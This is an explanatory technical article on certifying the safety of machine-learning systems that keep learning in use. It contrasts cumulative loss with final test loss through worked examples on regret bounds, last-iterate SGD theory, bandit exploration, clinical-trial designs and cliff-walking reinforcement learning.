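# Cumulative loss and final test loss in the safety certification of systems that keep learning

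## What do cumulative loss and final test loss count?

Developers of most machine-learning systems train a model on a body of data, stop the training, test the model on cases that were not in the training data, and release it. Other systems go on learning while people use them. For example, a fraud filter retrains as banks confirm which payments were fraudulent, and an advertising system adjusts which ads it shows after each click. Anyone who wants to know whether such a system is safe can look at two different numbers. Cumulative loss is the total of the errors the system made as it learned. Final test loss is the error rate of its latest version on a separate test.

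Evaluation before release mostly uses the final test. That works well enough for a system that never changes again, but a system that does change can score well on the test and have a poor record in use, or the reverse. This is a problem for anyone who has to issue a certificate, which is a claim, made at a stated confidence, that a system's risk stays below a limit under stated conditions.

### The online protocol

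An online learner makes decisions one after another and updates itself from the results. MIT's *Lecture Notes 09* (2024) breaks each round into five steps. An input arrives. The learner makes a prediction, which it cannot take back. It then sees the correct answer. It incurs a loss, a number for how bad the prediction was. Finally, it updates its model. The learner is therefore tested on each case before it trains on it.

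Write z_t for the case in round t, together with its correct answer, and h_t for the snapshot that decides it. A snapshot is one fixed version of the learner, as it stands between two updates. An update is any lasting change to what determines the system's behaviour. New weights (the numerical settings inside a model) count, and so does a stored memory, an added skill or a rewritten prompt. A chatbot with frozen weights that keeps notes from one conversation to the next, and draws on them later, is an online learner too. After T rounds,

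cumulative loss = loss(h_1, z_1) + loss(h_2, z_2) + … + loss(h_T, z_T).

If each error has a loss of 1 and each correct decision a loss of 0, cumulative loss is the number of errors. Each term is the loss on a decision the system actually made, with the snapshot in use at the time. In his 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi divides the sum by T and calls the average "sequential risk". He points out that it measures a learning algorithm on one particular run of data, whereas a conventional test measures a finished model.

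To measure final test loss, the tester takes the last snapshot, switches learning off, and averages its loss over separate test cases. This average estimates the snapshot's risk, meaning its expected loss on a new case from a stated distribution. The last snapshot, h_{T+1}, is produced by the update after round T, so it has not decided any of the T cases, and cumulative loss and final test loss have no term in common. *Logistic Regression Regret* (2020) makes the same distinction, between losses summed over the T rounds and the expected loss on an unseen example at round T+1. Theorists connect the two through online-to-batch conversion, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes as a way to turn online algorithms into algorithms for ordinary statistical learning.

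Unlike cumulative loss, risk also requires a distribution. If the cases come from an opponent who adapts, or from a world that follows no fixed pattern, there may be no stable distribution of new cases over which to take an expectation. Cumulative loss can still be computed, but it only records past errors, and a certificate has to be about the future.

Both measures depend on what goes into the loss. Task errors often need to be counted separately from violations, which are breaches of a safety constraint. The cost rate is the average safety cost per step over all of training. Adding up losses treats a hundred small errors as equal to one error a hundred times as bad. This is reasonable in a low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions can do much harm, but the sum needs more care in other settings.

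### Why harm follows the loss and not the regret

Much of the theory is about a third quantity, regret, which is the learner's cumulative loss minus the loss that a chosen comparator would have had on the same cases. The comparator is usually the best fixed policy.

Orabona motivates regret with a guessing game. In each round, an opponent picks a number between 0 and 1, and the player guesses it and incurs the squared difference as loss. Suppose the numbers are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ². Even a player who knows the distribution can do no better than guess its mean every time, which gives an expected total loss of σ²T over T rounds. It seems unfair to count this unavoidable loss against a learner, so regret subtracts it. The regret can be very small. A player who always guesses the average of the past numbers keeps it below 4 + 4 ln T, whatever numbers the opponent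 picks.

Over 10,000 rounds, with numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, that ceiling on the regret is about 41. The best fixed guess incurs a loss of about 833, so a player with zero regret would incur the same loss.

Regret is a learner's cumulative loss minus that of the best rule in a fixed set. It therefore doesn't measure total harm, which matters more when a system picks drug doses than in a guessing game. Suppose the best dosing rule in the set injures 5% of patients. A learner that matches this rule over 10,000 patients has zero regret but has injured 500 people. If a rule that injures only 1% is added to the set, the learner's regret rises to 400, although the number of injuries is still 500.

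MIT's notes use a more extreme case to show why the choice of benchmark matters. If the correct label is always the opposite of whatever the learner predicts, every learner errs in every round. Compared with the best conceivable method, good and bad learners alike then have regret that grows in proportion to T. By contrast, regret equals cumulative loss when the comparator makes no errors. For example, suppose some linear rule classifies every case correctly with a margin of at least γ, and no input is longer than R. The perceptron, a simple learning algorithm from the 1950s, then makes at most R²/γ² mistakes, however long the stream. If R is ten times γ, that is at most 100 mistakes. In general, a bound on regret limits harm only to the extent that somebody can show that the comparator itself does little harm.

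The name "regret" has probably not helped. Orabona recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced the quantity in 1951, called it "loss" and disliked the word "regret", which he found "charged with emotion".

### Three learners with the same total

In this example, three learners each make 10,000 decisions. Learner A starts badly and improves steadily. Learner B's error rate never changes. Learner C makes very few errors until decision 9,900, then becomes much worse. The table gives their expected numbers of errors.

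| Learner | Chance of error at decision t | First 100 decisions | All 10,000 | Last 100 decisions | Error rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5/√t | 9 | 99 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| B | 1% | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| C | 0.1%, then 90% for the last 100 | 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 90% |

A, B and C have the same cumulative loss but different final test losses. The difference matters if somebody freezes the last snapshots and uses them for another 10,000 decisions. At their final test error rates, A would make 50 more errors, B 100 and C 9,000.

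The final test's apparent advantage here depends on when it is run. At decision 9,900, C is the best of the three on both measures, with about 10 errors in total and an error rate of 0.1%. *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci, 2022) makes the general point that a test at one step need not represent the step before or after it, and reserves such tests for cases where both the data and the model are known to be stable. The final test also leaves out errors made early in learning. Learner A's final score of 0.5% is the best in the table, but the first person it served faced a 50% chance of an error, and about half of its errors fell in the first 2,500 decisions.

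*How to Retrain Online Models Optimally with Few Updates* (Sima, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plots the learner's risk against time. When the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the expected cumulative loss is the area under the curve. The final test loss estimates the curve's height at its right-hand end. Curves with the same area under them can end at very different heights.

### Four arrangements

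Which number matters more depends on who bears the errors, and on whether there is a last snapshot at all.

| Arrangement | Do errors made while learning fall on real people? | Does a final snapshot exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn in simulation, then freeze | No | Yes |
| Learn in the field, then freeze | Yes, until the freeze | Yes |
| Update in the field in tested batches | Yes, from snapshots that passed a test | One per batch, until the next replaces it |
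| Update after every case | Yes | No, only the snapshot of the moment |

When a system learns in simulation, its errors during training use up computing time but hurt nobody. The people it later serves use one fixed version, so final test loss is the right measure, provided the test cases resemble theirs.

When a system learns in the field and is then frozen, its losses affect two groups of people. In a clinical trial, one of MIT's examples of sequential decision-making, doctors choose a drug for each patient based on earlier results and recommend one drug at the end. The patients in the trial bear the cumulative loss, and the recommendation affects everyone treated afterwards. Theorists who care only about the recommendation use simple regret, which is how much worse the recommended option is than the best one. Simple regret leaves out all losses during the search, so a low value doesn't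 show how the patients in the trial fared.

With tested batches, each snapshot handles a run of cases before a new one replaces it. Sima and colleagues prove that if the updates come at doubling intervals, the expected cumulative loss is at most twice that of updating after every case. The proof assumes independent cases from one distribution, some rule available to the learner that makes no errors, and an expected error rate that never rises as data accumulate. If learner A updates only at decisions 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 8,192, it makes about 118 errors instead of 99, but its operators have 14 snapshots to test instead of 10,000. The bound does not apply to learner C, because its error rate jumps.

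A system that updates after every case has a final version only if someone stops the updates. Evaluators can still test the current version, but the next case may change the system.

### Testing on each case before training on it

Researchers mostly evaluate learners like this with prequential evaluation, in which they test the current snapshot on each new case, record the loss, then train on the case. The statistician Philip Dawid set out "the prequential approach" in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), combining "predictive" and "sequential" to name it. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (Vovk and Shafer, 2023), he said it grew out of his 1982 paper on whether probability forecasts match what happens. He complained that most of statistics and machine learning treats data as "a bag of exchangeable goodies", and he wanted statisticians to make statements that observations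 could prove wrong.

In his slides *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid describes a procedure in which a forecaster predicts the next observation, sees the outcome, and repeats this step by step until the whole series is judged at the end. One condition is "no peeping", since a forecast made after the outcome proves nothing. In 1999, Dawid and Vovk's *Prequential probability* turned forecasts into decisions and assessed a forecaster by the cumulative loss of the decisions the forecasts imply, so on this reading a prequential total is a cumulative loss.

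They also state that an assessment should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed, not on what the forecaster would have done with other data. This keeps hypothetical performance out of the record, but the record also leaves out dangerous cases that never arrived. A tester can include such cases in a test set on purpose.

In real systems, the correct answers arrive late, which also disrupts the loop of testing and then training on each case. *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) notes that evaluators must then match a stream of cases with a stream of delayed answers. In fraud detection, according to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), the usual remedy is to hold cases in a buffer, then test and train on them in chunks once the labels arrive. The system keeps making decisions in the meantime, so some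 of the harm happens before anyone can count it.

Haug and colleagues observe that a prequential average looks more pessimistic than a periodic test because it includes the poor early decisions. This is true of learner A, whose average of 1% is double its current error rate. For learner C, the same average is far too optimistic. A common fix is to average over recent decisions only, or to give old ones less weight. A window of the last 100 decisions correctly puts C's error rate at 90%. Similarly, *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020) scores its systems on chunks of data, partly because this does not penalize early mistakes.

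Forgiving early mistakes makes sense when choosing between algorithms, but much less sense when those mistakes harmed patients. The windowed figure is meant to estimate present risk, which *OEUVRE* (Pardeshi, Wilder and Singh, 2025) keeps strictly separate from the average over time. The full sum records the harm done, so it should include every loss. Published results often leave the choice of method unclear. Haug and colleagues compared the accuracy that five papers reported for one standard algorithm, the Hoeffding tree. On a single data set, the figures ranged from 66.83% to 80.34%. They attributed the spread to different evaluation strategies and unspecified details of the experiments.

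## Does a good result on one measure guarantee a good result on the other?

If the cases are independent draws from one distribution, a low cumulative loss guarantees a limit on the average risk of all the snapshots the learner went through. It does not guarantee that the last snapshot, which people usually deploy, has low risk. A good final test result gives even less assurance about cumulative loss, because a learner can get every decision wrong while learning and still reach an almost perfect test score.

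### From cumulative loss to average risk

Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, proved the main result, the online-to-batch theorem. Suppose that the cases are independent draws from one distribution and that every loss lies between 0 and 1. Write R(h) for the risk of snapshot h. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

[R(h_1) + R(h_2) + … + R(h_T)] / T ≤ (cumulative loss) / T + √((2/T) ln(1/δ)).

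The theorem needs no test set and puts almost no condition on the learner, which can be a neural network or a lookup table.

The proof depends on the order of events in each round. The learner builds h_t from earlier cases only, before case t arrives. Case t is therefore as new to h_t as a test case would be, and the expected loss on it, given the earlier rounds, is exactly R(h_t). The difference R(h_t) − loss(h_t, z_t) is the surprise in round t. Each surprise has an expected value of zero, whatever happened before, so the running total of surprises is a martingale, the mathematical model of a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The surprises need not be independent, since one odd case can affect all later snapshots, but the total still has no tendency to rise or fall.

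The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality limits how far a martingale can drift. If each surprise lies between −1 and 1, the chance that T of them add up to ε or more is at most exp(−ε²/(2T)). Setting this bound equal to δ gives ε = √(2T ln(1/δ)), and dividing by T gives the last term of the theorem. Orabona derives the same constant by the same steps.

A learner that makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions has an average loss of 1%. With δ = 0.05, the extra term is √(2 × 3.0 / 10,000), or about 2.4%. So with 95% confidence, the average risk of the 10,000 snapshots is at most 3.4%.

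Much of that margin comes from the inequality, which allows for losses that swing widely between 0 and 1, but errors at a rate of 1% fluctuate far less. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile, in *Improved Risk Tail Bounds for On-Line Algorithms*, later proved a tighter bound for snapshots selected from a run. According to *Online Learning: A Comprehensive Survey* (2018), this bound shrinks roughly as 1/T, instead of 1/√T, if the total loss stays constant as the run gets longer. In the example, an inequality suited to rare errors would lower the limit on the average risk to about 1.3%.

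### The last snapshot can be far worse than the average

The theorem averages over h_1 to h_T, which leaves out the last snapshot, h_{T+1}. If the final update reversed every answer the system gives, the cumulative loss would stay the same and the theorem would still hold.

Learner C from the previous section has an average risk of 1%, well inside the limit of 3.4%, but its latest snapshots have a risk of 90%. An average of 3.4% allows 340 of the 10,000 snapshots to be wrong on every case, and these could be the most recent 340. The limit does imply that at least half of the snapshots have a risk of 6.8% or less, but the latest ones may not be among them.

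One of several ways to turn a good average into a single deployable system is to average the snapshots' predictions. If each snapshot outputs a probability and the loss is the squared error, the loss is convex, so the loss of the average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. The risk of the averaged system is then also at most 3.4%. With learner C, the 100 bad snapshots could move the averaged output by at most 0.01.

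The error count is not a convex loss, so this argument doesn't cover it. For yes-or-no decisions, a majority vote among the snapshots still gives a weaker guarantee. The vote is wrong only where at least half of the snapshots are wrong, so its risk is at most twice the average, or 6.8%. The operator also has to keep every snapshot running. Averaging the weights instead would take much less computation, but the guarantee then requires the loss to be convex in the weights, and for neural networks it generally isn't.

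Another way is to draw one snapshot at random. Its expected risk equals the average risk for any loss function. But with learner C, one draw in 100 gives a system that is wrong 90% of the time. If the operator draws once and keeps the result, everyone served afterwards gets that snapshot, whereas drawing again for each case gives everyone the same 1% chance of an error.

Bhaskara, Cutkosky and colleagues (2026) proved in *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* that an operator who favours snapshots with good results can do worse than a blind draw if those results come only from the run itself. For example, suppose the first snapshot is right half the time. After a correct decision, the update produces a snapshot that is right 75% of the time, and after an error, one that is right 25% of the time. Each snapshot decides one case. An operator who picks the one that was right, and tosses a coin if there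 is a tie, gets an expected accuracy of 46.9%, compared with 50% for a random draw. The operator loses accuracy by keeping the first snapshot when it was right and the second was wrong, even though the second is more accurate.

Reusing data avoids this. Bhaskara and colleagues score snapshots from the first half of the run on cases from the second half, and show that the resulting choice is never worse in expectation than a random draw. This would help with learner A, whose early snapshots vary a lot, but not with learner C, because the method still draws uniformly from the second half, where all the bad snapshots are.

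The most direct way to choose a snapshot is to compare the candidates on held-out cases. In Orabona's version, the learner trains on half the data, and the tester picks the snapshot with the lowest loss on the other half. With N candidates and n held-out cases, the chosen snapshot's risk exceeds that of the best candidate by at most 2√(2 ln(2N/δ)/n), with probability 1 − δ. For 5,000 candidates, 5,000 held-out cases and δ = 0.05, this bound is 14 percentage points, which is too loose for most certificates. But the bound covers the worst case, and a hundred held-out cases would be plenty to distinguish learner C's good snapshots from its bad ones.

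Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also found a way to select a snapshot without setting data aside. They score each snapshot on all the cases that arrived after it, and add a penalty that is larger when there are fewer such cases. The last snapshot is not a candidate, because there are no later cases to test it on.

### Results for the last snapshot itself

In practice, people mostly deploy the last snapshot. *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* (2026) observes that they also monitor it and use it to decide when to stop. Much recent theoretical work is therefore about what can be proved for the last snapshot, mostly under stochastic gradient descent. After each case, this algorithm moves the weights a small step in the direction that would have reduced the loss on that case.

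For convex losses, with the standard step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/√t, the excess risk of the averaged weights falls at a rate of 1/√T, while that of the last weights falls more slowly, at log(T)/√T. *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Non-smooth Optimization* (2012) raised the question, for a related class of problems, of whether practitioners should return the last weights at all. Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Making the Last Iterate of SGD Information Theoretically Optimal*, then found step sizes that give the last weights the same guarantee as the average. Their schedule requires fixing the number of steps in advance.

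Kornowski and Shamir (2026) proved in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal* that this catch is unavoidable. If the step sizes don't depend on T, the best rate that the last weights can achieve at every stopping time is √(log(T)/T). The steps have to be small because the last one may overshoot, which in the worst case leaves an error at least as large as that step. But if the steps are too small in total, the learner doesn't get close to the best weights. The extra factor of √(ln T) is modest, about 3 for 10,000 steps, but it applies to the systems discussed here because a system that learns indefinitely has no planned last step.

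The worst cases in Kornowski and Shamir's proof depend on the learner adjusting many numbers at once. But with noise, the last iterate can be worse than the average even when the learner adjusts a single number, as *New Bounds for the Last Iterate of the Stochastic subGradient Method* (2026) shows for standard fixed step sizes. In the single-number case, this gap disappears if the noise is the same at all times and doesn't depend on the learner's current position.

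AdaGrad, a popular variant, can do much worse. It takes smaller steps after it has seen large gradients. In *Revisiting AdaGrad in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Ou and Wang (2026) construct a problem in which the learner sits at the best solution for a very long time without noise, so its steps stay large. A rare burst of noise then moves it a fixed distance away. The average hardly changes, because the burst affects only a few late snapshots, but the last snapshot has the full error. Ou and Wang conclude that no rate of convergence, however slow, holds for the last snapshot across all such problems. Learner C fails in the same way. But the noise in Ou and Wang's problem depends on time and on the learner's history, so their result doesn't rule out better guarantees for independent cases.

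A designer can also change the learner so that its last snapshot is an average. In *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration*, Cutkosky (2019) has the system act on the running average of the algorithm's proposals and compute each update at that average. The last point played then has the usual guarantee, and the regret stays low as well. This seems the neatest solution where it applies, but like the other methods, it needs a convex loss. None of these theorems replaces a test of the last snapshot of a large neural network.

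### From test loss to cumulative loss

Suppose a bank flags a payment as fraudulent if its fraud score, between 0 and 1, is at or above some threshold. The learner isn't given the correct threshold. It receives scores with their correct labels and picks any threshold that agrees with all of them.

If the scores are random, a few hundred examples are enough. The learner errs only on scores between its own threshold and the true one. This range can contain more than 1% of payments only if the sample contains none of the 1% of payments just above the true threshold, or none of the 1% just below it. With m examples, the chance of either is at most 2 × 0.99^m, which is less than 2e^(−m/100). Setting this bound to 0.05 gives m = 100 ln 40, or about 369, so after 369 random examples the learner's risk is below 1% with 95% confidence.

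The learner's cumulative loss on random payments is also small. If the learner sets its threshold at the lowest score of any fraud so far, it errs only when a new fraud scores lower than every earlier one. The kth fraud has a 1/k chance of doing so, so the expected number of errors over 10,000 payments is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000, or about 9.8.

Now suppose an adversary chooses the payments, starting with one that has a score of 0.5. Whatever the learner predicts, the adversary says the opposite is correct, which is possible because the threshold could be on either side of that score. If the payment was legitimate, the threshold must be above 0.5, and the next score is 0.75. If it was fraudulent, the next score is 0.25. Each round halves the range of possible thresholds but never empties it. After 10,000 rounds the learner has made 10,000 errors, and some threshold still agrees with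 every label.

The final test does not reveal these errors. After 20 rounds, the range of possible thresholds is less than a millionth wide. A snapshot with its threshold in that range has a risk below one in a million on evenly spread scores, although the learner has been wrong 20 times out of 20. Each error narrows the range and so lowers the upper limit on the snapshot's test loss. Training on 369 random examples beforehand doesn't prevent the errors, because the adversary can start in the gap between the two examples nearest the threshold.

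The adversary doesn't have to react to the learner. If a fair coin decides each label in advance, any learner will be wrong in half the rounds on average. Anyone who searches for the threshold by repeated halving would produce much the same sequence of cases.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

Learning theory has a number for each of these situations. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set of cases that the available rules can label in every possible way. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1 because they can label a single score either way, but no threshold flags the lower of two scores and passes the higher one. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) recounts that the VC dimension determines whether a learner can succeed when cases are independent draws from one distribution.

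An adversary can wait for one answer before choosing the next case, so the Littlestone dimension uses a tree instead of a set. Each node is a case, with one branch for each label, and every path down the tree must agree with at least one available rule. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that meets this condition. For thresholds, *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) builds the tree by putting the midpoint at the top, the quarter and three-quarter points below it, and so on. Every interval has a midpoint, so the tree can continue to any depth and the dimension is infinite. The adversary's bisection follows one path down this tree.

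The Littlestone dimension also determines how many errors an adversary can force. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) restates Nick Littlestone's 1987 result that some learner can keep its errors below a fixed number on every sequence if and only if the dimension is finite. The result assumes that the correct labels always follow one of the available rules. Such guarantees are rare. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* gives one example of a class with finite dimension, the rules that flag at most k cases, which has dimension k, but calls such classes "somewhat contrived".

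Rounding changes this for thresholds. If only 1,024 thresholds are possible, the learner can predict by majority vote among those it hasn't yet ruled out. Each error rules out at least half of those remaining, so the learner makes at most 10 errors, however long the stream is. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) describes this halving algorithm, and the calculation in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) implies that no learner can guarantee fewer errors. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) has a similar result for an adversary with limited precision. With a precision of 0.001 on scores between 0 and 1, the adversary can force 8 errors.

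The infinite dimension therefore matters less in practice for thresholds than it might seem, but the halving argument is nearly useless for large models. A network with a million 16-bit weights has up to 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so the argument only bounds its errors at 16 million.

The number of errors depends on the order of the cases as well as on the cases themselves. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* shows that a learner that chooses the order can learn a threshold with two errors at worst. *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) shows that an adversary that chooses the order can force more, even if it has to announce all the cases, but not their labels, beforehand. It presents the middle case first, then the quarter points, then the eighths, and so on, and forces an error in each group. With 1,023 cases, that makes 10 errors.

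Sometimes the algorithm is at fault, and a better one would do well on the same sequence. In an example from MIT's notes, the learner picks a number between −1 and 1 in each round, always choosing the one that would have been best so far, which is a natural way to get a good final test score. If the loss is half the chosen number in round one, and after that alternates between minus the number and the number itself, the learner jumps between −1 and 1 and loses 1 in every round after the first. Over 10,000 rounds it loses 9,999, while always picking 0 would lose nothing. Gradient descent with small steps has a regret of at most 100 on any such sequence.

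### What a change in the cases does

The online-to-batch theorem requires each new case to come from the distribution that defines the risk, whatever happened before. If the distribution drifts, the martingale argument still holds, but each surprise is now the difference between the loss and the snapshot's risk on that round's distribution. A record of 100 errors in 10,000 then still bounds the average risk the snapshots had at the time, but not the risk of any snapshot on tomorrow's cases.

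Predicting future errors from test loss requires assuming that future cases come from the same distribution as the test cases and that the snapshot does not change after testing. If both assumptions hold, a risk of 1% means 100 expected errors over the next 10,000 decisions. If a fraction q of the cases changes, the error rate of a frozen snapshot can rise by as much as q. Suppose the bank's threshold is slightly off, so that the filter is wrong on payments with scores between 0.50 and 0.51, which make up 1% of the total. If 20% of payments move into that band and the rest stay spread as before, the error rate rises from 1% to 20.8%.

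A learner that kept updating would soon correct its threshold and probably add only a few errors to its total. But systems that learn in use can also cause the data to change. When a fraud filter starts to block one kind of payment, fraudsters try another, so the cases the filter sees next depend on its current snapshot. Cumulative loss then no longer estimates risk on any fixed distribution, and a test set collected before the change doesn't contain the new kind of payment.

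## Does finding the best final system require more errors along the way?

The fraud filter in the previous section received the correct label of every payment, whatever it had predicted. Many systems receive only the result of the option they chose. A doctor who prescribes drug A finds out how the patient does on drug A and learns nothing about drug B. To find out whether B is better, the doctor has to give it to someone, and that patient may do worse than on A. Researchers call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means using the option that looks best so far.

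This suggests that a learner that avoids errors also misses information it needs to find the best system. This trade-off has been proved for the simplest problems of this kind, but the proof applies only in the long run. With limited data, the learner that makes fewer errors often ends up with the better system too. In experiments with simulated robots, some methods that passed a final safety test had broken the safety limit during training, but breaking it more often did not reliably lead to a better result.

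### A lower bound for bandits

The simplest model is the multi-armed bandit. A learner has K options, each with a fixed but unknown average reward. In each of n rounds, the learner picks one option and sees its reward. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, also have the learner recommend one option at the end. Cumulative regret, R_n, is the sum over all rounds of the gap between the best option's average reward and the chosen option's average reward. Simple regret, r_n, is the same gap for the recommended option.

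Low cumulative regret guarantees fairly low simple regret. If the learner draws its recommendation at random from the n choices it made, its expected simple regret equals its expected cumulative regret divided by n. (A randomly drawn snapshot has the average risk for the same reason.) The cumulative regret of a good algorithm grows in proportion to ln n, so this simple regret falls in proportion to ln(n)/n.

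The theorem limits how much faster it can fall. Suppose that every reward is 0 or 1, and that on every such problem the learner's expected cumulative regret is at most some constant times ε(n), a function of the number of rounds. Take any three or more options with different success rates, all below 100%, and let Δ be the gap between the best and the second best. Then, for at least one ordering of the options,

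E[r_n] ≥ (Δ/2) exp(−D ε(n)),

where D depends on the options and on the learner's guarantee, but not on n. The ordering matters because a learner that always picks option 1 has no regret at all when option 1 happens to be the best.

If ε(n) is ln n, the right-hand side is proportional to n^(−D), so simple regret can fall only polynomially. If cumulative regret grows in proportion to n, the bound allows simple regret to fall exponentially. A simple strategy achieves this by trying all options equally often and recommending the one with the best average. Bubeck and colleagues show that its expected simple regret is at most the sum of Δ_i exp(−Δ_i² n/K) over the inferior options, where Δ_i is the gap for option i and n is a multiple of K.

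For example, suppose three drugs cure 50%, 40% and 30% of patients, and 1,000 patients take each drug. The chance of recommending the wrong drug is then at most about 1 in 22,000. But the trial cures 300 fewer people than if everyone had taken the best drug.

### Why the bound holds

The proof considers a run of bad luck in which the best and worst options have both failed every time the learner tried them. The learner then has no evidence to tell them apart. If it recommends one of them, it will be wrong at least half the time under one of the two ways of labeling them "best" and "worst", and any third option it recommends is also wrong.

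The probability of this bad luck depends on how often the learner tries each option. An option with success rate μ fails m times in a row with probability (1 − μ)^m. A learner with low cumulative regret has to keep m small, because an option that always fails is probably a bad one, and trying bad options repeatedly adds regret. The same limit applies to the best option, because the learner has not yet identified it.

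Suppose the best option succeeds half the time, and a low-regret learner gives up on an option after about 2 ln n failures in a row, where n is the number of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, that is 14 tries, and the best option has a 1 in 16,384 chance of failing all of them. A learner that instead divides the rounds equally among three options tries each one 333 times, and the chance that the best option fails every time is below 1 in 10^100. Doubling the number of rounds squares this probability, but divides the low-regret learner's by only about 2.6.

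Designers can choose a point between these extremes. The UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm scores each option by its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(α ln t / m), where t is the round and m is the number of times the learner has tried the option. The learner picks the option with the highest score, so it returns to a rarely tried option once that option's bonus has grown enough. Raising α makes the learner explore more. If the learner recommends the option it tried most often, its simple regret after n rounds is at most a constant times n^(−2(α−1)) for large n. Going from α = 2 to α = 3 improves this bound from order 1/n² to order 1/n⁴, but raises the main term in the bound on cumulative regret by half.

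### The low-regret learner can still win

Bubeck and colleagues stress that their lower bound is asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as n becomes very large. For moderate n, they found that UCB often gave better recommendations than equal sampling, mostly when there were many options. With 20 options and 400 rounds, equal sampling tries each option 20 times, even those that were obviously bad after the first few tries. UCB soon concentrates on the options that still look good, which are also the ones most likely to be recommended by mistake.

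Their simulations used 20 options and 10,000 repetitions. With few rounds, up to about 80 in one of the experiments, neither strategy was clearly better, and with a moderate number UCB did better. The plots never showed equal sampling overtaking UCB. By the time it does, simple regret is usually so small that it can be below the computer's precision. A difference of that size wouldn't affect a certificate.

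The trade-off also nearly disappears if the guarantee has to cover every possible set of options. Equal sampling and UCB then both have worst-case simple regret of √(K/n), up to logarithmic factors, and no strategy can improve on that rate. In the worst case, the gaps between options are so small that the learner cannot reliably tell the options apart in n rounds, however it divides its tries.

Simple regret and average regret per round can also both go to zero. Bubeck and colleagues describe a schedule that alternates single rounds of exploration with periods of using the current recommendation, which last one round at first and one round longer each time. After 10,000 rounds, the learner has explored only about 141 times. Exploring so rarely reduces errors, but it learns only from those 141 rounds, so its recommendation is no better than 141 rounds of pure exploration would give.

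### Clinical trials

Which regret to minimize depends on whether errors during the search matter. Bubeck and colleagues contrast a trial for a severe disease with a test of a cosmetic cream. The patients in the trial are ill, so every wrong treatment counts and cumulative regret is the right measure. A cosmetics company tests several formulas in a stage separate from selling the product, so only the quality of the formula it chooses matters.

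Both cumulative loss and final test loss matter in most clinical trials. In *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) compared bandit designs with the usual fixed randomization, in which each treatment gets a predetermined share of the patients. The bandit designs gave more patients the better treatment but had much lower statistical power, the probability that a trial detects a real difference between treatments.

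For example, suppose one drug cures 30% of patients and another cures 50%, and the trial has 200 patients. The table compares an even split with one in which 180 patients get the better drug. It uses the normal approximation and a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| | 100 patients on each drug | 180 on the better drug, 20 on the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cures in the trial | 80 | 96 |
| Power | 84% | 45% |
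| Chance that the worse drug looks better | 0.16% | 3.3% |

With the uneven split, 16 more people are cured, but the trial is more likely than not to miss the difference between the drugs. Only 20 patients get the worse drug, so its cure rate remains very uncertain, and extra patients on the better drug do little to help detect the difference. In a real bandit trial, early luck also affects the split, which the table leaves out.

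Even with the uneven split, the better drug comes out ahead about 97% of the time. So the trial usually finds the right drug but often can't show that it's right. This is a problem for certification, which needs a claim at a stated confidence. Supporting such a claim requires enough cases on the inferior option, which a low-regret learner avoids.

The even split is worth its 16 lost cures only if the recommendation will affect enough people. If everyone after the trial receives the drug that looked better, the even split yields about 0.0063 more cures per later patient, so it makes up for the lost cures after roughly 2,500 later patients. That is a small number for a common disease, but a trial for a rare disease may include a large share of all the patients there will be for years, and the uneven split could then be the better choice.

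Villar, Bowden and Wason also proposed a compromise for trials with several experimental treatments. It reserves a fixed share of patients for the control treatment and allocates the rest with a bandit rule. This restores much of the power, because every comparison uses the control group.

### Walking along a cliff

Reinforcement learning extends the bandit problem to cases where an action also changes the situation in which the learner chooses next. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* has a well-known example in which the learner that finds the better final route makes more errors while learning it.

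The learner moves on a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten squares between the two are a cliff. The learner loses 1 point for each step. Stepping off the cliff loses it 100 points and sends it back to the start. The shortest safe route goes up one square, along the edge and down again, which takes 13 steps. A route along the top row takes 17. The learner explores by moving in one of the four directions at random 10% of the time.

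Sutton and Barto compare two algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both estimate how many points will follow each move from each square, and revise the estimate after every step. Q-learning revises it as if the learner will make the best available move next. Sarsa uses the move the learner actually makes next, which is sometimes random.

Q-learning therefore learns the 13-step route along the edge, which is the best route if the learner never makes a random move. But while it explores, each step beside the cliff has a 2.5% chance of a fall. The route has 11 such steps, counting the one from the start, so about one attempt in four ends in a fall. Because the learner tries again after each fall, it averages about 0.32 falls per journey and loses 32 points to them.

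Sarsa includes these falls in its estimates. Walking the ten squares along the edge loses about 25 points to falls on average, whereas the detour along the top adds 4 steps, so Sarsa learns a longer route away from the edge. It scores better than Q-learning during learning but worse in a test with exploration switched off, where Q-learning scores −13 and Sarsa scores −17 if it uses the top row.

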